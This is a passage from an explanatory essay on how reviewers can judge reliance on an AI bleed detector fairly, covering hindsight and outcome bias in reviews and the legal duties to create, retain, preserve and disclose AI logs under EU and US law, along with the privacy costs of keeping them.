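The hospital could prevent such guesses by putting the 02:10 scan in a batch with 19 other "no bleed" results from the same month, most of them correct. This would also show how strict the reviewers are. If they criticised the radiologist for signing after 50 seconds, they would also have to criticise every colleague who signed as quickly on a scan with no bleed. They might also find someone who relied on a result unreasonably even though it was correct.

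In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, each student rated both the good-ending and bad-ending versions of the same story, placed some distance apart. They gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. But they still favoured the good ending in 44% of pairs, so showing reviewers both kinds of case doesn't eliminate the bias if they know which is which.

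### Fixing the standard beforehand

A hospital could also decide in advance what counts as reasonable reliance, for example by setting the error rate above which radiologists must read every image slowly. This would keep reviewers from picking out facts that seem important only in hindsight, as Fischhoff's students did with the British officers.

Research on a similar practice in science is discouraging. Many scientists now preregister their studies by writing down their questions and analysis plans before they see the results. One hope was that this would reduce hindsight bias. Rubin discusses a survey by Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting conference posters. It found no relation between preregistering a study and how expected the results seemed afterwards (a correlation of −0.01). But a survey is weaker evidence than a trial, and a rule that reviewers must apply may constrain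 them more than a plan scientists wrote for themselves.

A fixed standard probably does more against hindsight bias than against outcome bias. Baron and Hershey gave their participants every relevant probability, and the outcome still swayed them. But they didn't give them a rule for turning the probabilities into a verdict. If the hospital's rule required a slow check only at error rates of 1 in 800 or higher, a reviewer who wanted to condemn the radiologist for skipping the check at 1 in 1,000 would have to argue openly against the rule.

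### Asking what colleagues would have done

Reviewers often ask whether a competent colleague would have acted differently. People answer this question with the outcome in mind, even though it sounds objective. When Fischhoff asked students to guess what others who didn't know the ending had said, their guesses were 8.7 points too high on average, not significantly better than the original 10.8.

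A related question, popular in emergency medicine, is whether the reviewer would have done something differently. *How to Identify Errors* (Wallace, 2023) summarises a study of 6,672 patients whose care went through quality review, in which clinicians rated the care and also answered this question. Their answers picked out 97.4% of the cases rated as errors. The question is therefore a quick way to find cases for a closer look, but it isn't a check on bias, because the same reviewers gave both the ratings and the answers, and any hindsight would affect both.

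Observing what colleagues do is better than asking what they would have done. The hospital could add the scan to the normal work of 20 radiologists who know nothing about the case, with "no bleed, 0.96" on the screen. If 11 of them missed the bleed, it would be hard to claim that any careful reader would have seen it. If only one did, the radiologist would have more to explain. Neither result would settle whether the reliance was reasonable, since a whole department can share a bad habit.

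### Separating learning from blame

Hospitals and accident investigators often separate the inquiry into what went wrong from any decision about punishment. This encourages people to speak openly, but it probably doesn't remove either bias, since neither Baron and Hershey's students nor the anaesthetists were punishing anyone.

Reviewers still have good reason to ask the two questions separately, because people answer them differently. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants held decision-makers more responsible for selfish behaviour when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's, but didn't punish them more. A panel that asked its members only how responsible the radiologist was would not learn what they thought should happen to her. Baron and Hershey also accept that it can make sense to punish people more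 when the damage is worse, whereas the quality of a decision doesn't depend on the damage.

Hindsight bias also harms inquiries meant only for learning. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), people who don't notice how much an event has changed their view also underestimate how much they have to learn. If the missed bleed seems obvious in hindsight, the hospital will conclude that the radiologist should have looked harder, and it may never test the update. A panel can avoid this by asking what would have caught the bleed regardless of who was on duty. The answer might be to test the update or change the display order, and the hospital could do either without deciding whether the radiologist had been careless.

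## Duties to keep and disclose the record, and the case against keeping everything

A panel can review the 02:10 scan fairly only if the records still exist and whoever holds them hands them over. Four legal duties can affect this, and they begin at different times:

| Duty | When it applies | In the CT case |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Before anything has gone wrong | The vendor builds a detector that logs its version and output. |
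| Retain | For a set period, whether or not anyone complains | The hospital keeps the log for at least six months. |
| Preserve | Once someone can expect a lawsuit or investigation | The hospital stops its software from deleting anything about this scan. |
| Disclose | When someone with a right to the record asks for it | The hospital gives the log to the patient's lawyer. |

An organisation can fulfil one of these duties and breach another. Tesla kept the data from the Florida crash but told the plaintiffs it had none. A hospital that never switched on its viewer's log has nothing to preserve or disclose. Unless the law requires it to create a log, it may face less legal trouble than a hospital that logged everything and then lost some of it.

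### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act includes duties to create and keep logs for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and many products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In the CT case, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

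- Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system once it is in use.
- Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, as activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out.
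- Under Article 26, deployers have the same duty for the logs they control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. For both, other laws can change the period, especially data protection law.

None of these duties applies yet. Most of the Act was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, which would normally include the bleed detector. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore use an old detector for years without these duties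 applying to it.

Six months may also be too short, since a patient may have several years to sue. The period appropriate to a medical device's purpose could well be longer than that minimum, but no court has decided how long.

Article 12 also doesn't list the fields a bleed detector must log. It prescribes minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general test, under which a log is deficient if it lacks the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity or any risk warnings, or if nobody can link it to a version. These details would help a reviewer, but the test is the researchers' interpretation, not the Act's wording. The duty to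 retain logs also covers only those the AI system generates, so it probably excludes the image viewer's record of what the radiologist opened.

A company with a retention policy may still be unable to find its logs. The privacy association IAPP observes that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

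The postponing regulation did add something close to a preservation duty by letting the EU's AI Office order the operators it supervises to retain any data needed to check whether they comply with the Act. The Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.

### Preserving evidence for an American lawsuit

In US federal courts, a party has to preserve relevant evidence as soon as it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Lawyers usually issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting relevant material, including through automatic clean-ups. The hospital in the CT case shouldn't wait for a letter from the patient's lawyer, because a missed bleed that caused serious injury is an obvious reason to sue. The hospital should also tell the vendor about the bleed the same day, since the vendor may not otherwise know.

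The hold must include more than emails and reports. EDRM (2026), writing about companies under antitrust review, says that litigation holds now cover "model artifacts" and that lawyers need to interview the data-science team. For the bleed detector, these artifacts would include the weights and configuration of both versions and the data behind the validation report.

Courts expect parties to take reasonable, not perfect, steps to preserve evidence. They weigh the burden of preserving it against the stakes, the importance of the evidence, and each party's resources. It is therefore easy to justify keeping two model versions and the records of one scan, but hard to justify suspending every deletion in the hospital.

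Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, rewritten in 2015, covers electronic evidence that a party has lost. A judge works through these questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is there no way to restore the information or get it from somewhere else?
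4. If all of this is true, did the loss harm the other side's case? The judge may then order measures to repair the harm, but no more than that requires.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, let or make the jury presume so, or decide the case against that party.

Suppose the hospital's viewer deletes its logs after 30 days:

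| What happened | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| Nobody discovered the bleed until day 60. | No measures, because the hospital had no reason to expect a lawsuit when the log disappeared |
| The hospital knew on the first day and forgot to suspend deletion, but the viewer's manufacturer has a copy. | No measures, because the copy replaces the log |
| The hospital forgot, and nobody has a copy. | Measures to repair the harm, such as letting the patient's lawyer tell the jury about the loss |
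| A manager saw that the log was damaging and let the software delete it. | The judge may tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable |

Some courts used to allow this presumption when a party had only been careless. The committee that drafted the 2015 rule rejected that approach because information lost through carelessness might have helped the party that lost it. Many malpractice suits go to state courts, whose rules may set a different standard for the hospital.

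### The order to keep ChatGPT's outputs

A preservation order can affect millions of people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers and authors sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the publishers feared that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT outputs that reproduced their work. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. These included chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days.

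OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them.

The parties then negotiated, and in October Wang ended the general obligation with effect from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and future data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* treats this as an example of a broad order giving way to a narrower arrangement. The dispute then moved to disclosure, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

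A sample of chats suits a copyright case, where the publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. It is almost useless for judging whether one person's reliance was reasonable, because it probably won't include that person's chat. Someone who needs a particular chat must have saved it herself or depend on the provider having kept all of them.

### What American prosecutors will ask

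On 3 December 2026 the US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on companies that use AI. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), he told them to evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions, warnings and actions, and of what the AI system did. They should also ask whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

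Under the memorandum, prosecutors are to consider whether a company's choice of zero data retention was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. A hospital could have good reasons to stop a vendor from storing its patients' details. But if it drafted reports with the vendor's language model and neither of them kept the prompts or drafts, a reviewer would have nothing to examine. The hospital could avoid this by keeping its own log while the vendor stored nothing.

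Smalley (2026) notes in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the DOJ guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular recordkeeping procedure. It still gives companies a reason to keep records, because it supplements the criteria prosecutors use to judge a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges. Poor controls don't usually prove criminal intent, and prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible programme that failed.

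The Department of Justice (2026) says the guidance applies to companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the US government's new official term for AI. It could therefore apply to an ordinary hospital, for example in an investigation of fraudulent billing, but not in a malpractice suit brought by a patient. Robinson says it is still an open question how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted data to comply with privacy law.

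### Should a missing record count against someone?

The strongest duties to keep records would mean little if losing them had no consequences. The argument for holding a gap against the party that could have prevented it has four premises:

1. A reviewer needs a certain fact, and no other source can establish it well.
2. One party could have recorded the fact at a reasonable cost, and the others couldn't.
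3. That party knew, or should have known, that a reviewer might need it.
4. If missing records never cost that party anything, it does better by not keeping those that might hurt it.

The reviewer should therefore decide the missing fact against that party, unless the party can show otherwise.

There are two ways to defend this conclusion. The first is that a gap in the record is evidence of what the missing logs contained. Suppose half of the hospital's logs in disputed cases would hurt its defence. If staff delete 40% of these harmful logs and 10% of the harmless ones, then 80% of the missing logs were harmful (0.20/0.25). But if software deletes every log after six months, 50% of the missing logs were harmful, the same share as among all the logs. The gap is evidence only if the logs' contents affected which ones went missing, and Rule 37(e) comes close to this condition by requiring intent.

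The second defence rests on incentives and fairness. A hospital that never records anything leaves no suspicious deletions, so the first defence doesn't cover it. A law meant to ensure that records are made has to penalise missing records, whatever they would have contained.

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended "logging by design", a duty on producers to make technology record its own operation if that information is typically essential for finding out whether a risk of the technology had materialised. The duty would apply only where logging was proportionate, given its cost, the size of the risk, other sources of information and the rights of other people. If the log was missing, or the victim couldn't get reasonable access to it, a court would presume whatever fact the log should have helped to prove. An operator that had to pay because of this could recover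 the money from a producer that hadn't built in the logging.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU adopted part of this idea in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. If an injured person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. This plausibility test seems easier to satisfy than the requirement to identify a specific deficiency, which defeated the plaintiffs in the LinkedIn case.

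A court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence as ordered, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble gives an example of the second case, a product without the logging functions that the law requires. In either case, the manufacturer can try to prove that the product wasn't defective.

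These rules will reinforce Article 12 of the AI Act. Once that article applies to medical devices, a vendor whose detector can't log its operation may have to prove that the detector wasn't defective. Until then, unless another law requires a log, a vendor that never made one may be able to say truthfully that it has nothing to disclose.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Software that is substantially modified later can count as a new product. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive itself against a private company. A reviewer therefore has to check the national law, its date, and when the vendor supplied or changed the detector.

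Even where it applies, the presumption concerns the detector and its manufacturer. It doesn't determine whether the radiologist's reliance was reasonable, and national law still governs claims that she or the hospital was negligent. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with disclosure rules and presumptions for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When a presumption would be unfair

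The second premise is often false. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on systems that screen job applicants. They found that a company building on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance with the AI Act, even though the Act makes it responsible. The organisation that uses the system then struggles to oversee it.

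A large hospital can address this problem by demanding the records in its contract, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever terms the vendor offers. In that case, it would be fairer to count the missing records against the vendor, as the expert group's right of recovery would partly do.

A presumption can also hurt someone who never controlled the log. If the image viewer's log is missing, a court might reasonably presume against the hospital that its display was badly designed, but it should not presume against the radiologist that she never opened the images. The hospital shouldn't be able to use the missing log to blame her either.

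The same caution applies to a log that exists but has no entry for an event. One of the model essays from ComplexDiscovery argues that a missing entry is evidence only if the software could record the event and was set to do so. In the discussion after the essay, the fictional student concludes that whoever relies on the missing entry should have to prove both, but admits to knowing of no court decision that requires this. The principle is sound even without such a decision. If the viewer logs one scan in 100, a missing entry is almost no evidence of whether the radiologist opened the images.

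The third premise raises a different problem. If any missing fact can count against a hospital, its safest policy is to record everything. A presumption should therefore cover only facts the hospital knew in advance it had to record, such as the fields in the sample record for the CT case.

### Patients, users and staff

Some of the best reasons to record less concern the people whose words and actions are logged. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires, and forbids organisations to keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. It gives health data extra protection. The chance that one patient in a thousand will sue is a poor reason to keep every detail about all of them indefinitely.

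A piece in Corporate Compliance Insights opposing the Justice Department's policy on disappearing messages argues that such demands have no stopping point. If companies must record every video call because the software allows it, the piece argues, they might as well have to write up every in-person conversation. This is a good objection to a rule that organisations must record whatever they can, but it is much weaker against requiring a short list of facts about decisions that could seriously harm someone.

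Confidentiality matters more for language models than for bleed detectors, because people put so much into their prompts. A doctor might include a patient's history, and a lawyer might include a client's secrets. The OpenAI order also showed that a lawsuit can stop a company from deleting chats as promised, even when the user has no part in the suit.

Staff also have reason to find logging intrusive. The log that could clear the radiologist of signing without looking could also let a manager rank her colleagues by how quickly they read. Under the AI Act, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this doesn't limit what managers do with the log. If radiologists expect to be ranked, they may leave images open for longer without reading them, which would make the log worse evidence.

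Stored prompts can also leak, and deleting them removes that risk. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys.

Storing the records costs far less than the staff time needed to find and redact them. If each head scan produced 200 events, and each event took up the 512 bytes that the recorder for AI agents needed, a hospital with 25,000 scans a year would need about 2.6 gigabytes for each year's records. If someone needed five minutes to find and redact each record, 4,000 records would take 333 hours.

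### Heppner and the cost of candid notes

People may also stop writing honestly if they expect an opponent to read what they write. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a New York federal court ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

Heppner had already received a grand jury subpoena when, according to ComplexDiscovery, he entered information from his lawyers into a consumer AI service, generated about 31 documents outlining a defence, and later gave them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that he couldn't withhold the documents because an AI service isn't a lawyer, its terms allowed the provider to disclose what he typed, including to the government, and his lawyers hadn't asked him to prepare them.

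A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan had reached the opposite result, allowing a litigant without a lawyer to withhold questions put to an AI tool because they were preparation for the case. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Sharing a confidential conversation with any outsider can end lawyer-client privilege, while preparation for a lawsuit usually loses its protection only if it reaches the opponent or is likely to. The Michigan litigant also had no lawyer, so the work didn't have to be done at a lawyer's direction.

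Suppose the radiologist learned of the bleed and asked a chatbot that evening whether she had trusted the detector too much. The patient's lawyer might be able to obtain the conversation. Her own lawyer would probably tell her not to write such things, but her honest thoughts could help the hospital prevent another missed bleed.

Heppner's case is not a good argument against an event record, though, because his notes were reflections on past events, whereas an event record shows what happened while someone was making a decision. The two can have different rules. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of errors to specialised organisations in confidence, but it doesn't protect the original medical records. Under a similar division, the patient's lawyer would have access to the log from 02:10, and the radiologist's later thoughts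 about it could stay confidential.

### Are federal employees' prompts records?

The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises agencies that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Prompts are likely to be records if employees save them in an agency system and either circulate them or use them for official purposes. Outputs are likely to be records if employees save them there and use them for official business. Agencies don't have to keep unused results or private notes made for "personal convenience", according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

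The guidance treats use in decision-making as one sign that something is a record, which resembles the definition of reliance. It also avoids keeping every idle question. But Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies protect their decisions from oversight when they don't create records of their AI interactions.

Excluding unused results from the record can mislead a later reviewer. An official might ask a chatbot ten times whether a grant breaks a new policy, get "no" nine times and "yes" once, and save only the "yes". Under the guidance, the other nine answers would probably not be records. The reviewer would think the official had followed the AI's advice, without knowing that she kept asking until she got the answer she wanted.

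The guidance on audit trails has a similar weakness. An agency's log of what employees did on an AI platform becomes a record if, for example, the agency saves it and uses it in an investigation. If nobody suspects anything for a year, the agency may already have deleted the log.

The National Archives also lets agencies destroy some records quickly. They can destroy "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days, as soon as they stop needing them, and "intermediary" records once they have used them to create a later record. An AI's first draft could count as an intermediary record. California, by contrast, requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report.

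### Between keeping everything and keeping nothing

Organisations can combine several ways of limiting what they keep or who can see it:

| Approach | How it works | What a reviewer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered retention | Keep a few essential facts for years and sensitive details for a shorter time | Details of errors that come to light late |
| Longer storage for high-risk uses | Keep more about a bleed detector than about a tool that schedules meetings | Harm from a use that seemed harmless |
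| Redaction | Remove names and other identifying details | The link to a particular patient, or context that explains the decision |
| Sealed storage | Encrypt the details and open them only after a defined event | Everything in them, if someone loses the key |
| Restricted access | Let only certain people see the record, and log each time they do | Nothing, if they cooperate |

Redaction is useful for incident reports that many hospitals will read, but it doesn't work for the file on which a reviewer has to judge one radiologist and one patient. For the bleed detector, tiered retention with a sealed middle tier would be better:

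| Tier | Contents | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Open to authorised staff | Version, configuration, output, score, time of display, validation report, notices about updates, time of signature | As long as the hospital keeps the scan |
| Sealed | Images opened and for how long, workload, changes to the draft report | One year, unless something locks the record |
| Never recorded | Every mouse movement, where the radiologist's eyes went | |

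The sealed record would lock automatically when a later scan or report contradicts the result. A complaint or an investigation would also lock it, and the patient or the radiologist could ask for a lock. Opening a sealed record would take two keys, one held by the hospital's records officer and the other by a staff representative, so a manager couldn't browse through reading times. Neither keyholder could defy a court order by withholding a key.

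The hospital would also lock a random 2% of results, to give reviewers ordinary cases for comparison.

Suppose the detector returns 4,000 "no bleed" results in a year and four of them are wrong. Within the year, contradictions and complaints lead the hospital to lock the records of three of the wrong results and 37 correct ones. With the 80 in the random sample, the hospital would keep sealed details for about 120 results, or 3% of the total, and the essential facts about all 4,000.

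In the CT case, the colleague's report of a bleed would lock the record eleven hours after the scan. Hospital staff would then send the vendor a litigation hold covering both versions of the model.

A patient would be worse off if nobody noticed the missed bleed within the year. A reviewer would still know which version read the scan and how long the radiologist took to sign, but not whether she had opened the images. The hospital could show that its software had deleted the details on a fixed schedule, so their absence wouldn't be evidence that they were damaging. But those details might have cleared the radiologist. If the hospital thinks losing the details of one error in four is too much, it can keep them sealed for three years instead of one, but it would then hold three times as much sensitive data about its patients and staff.
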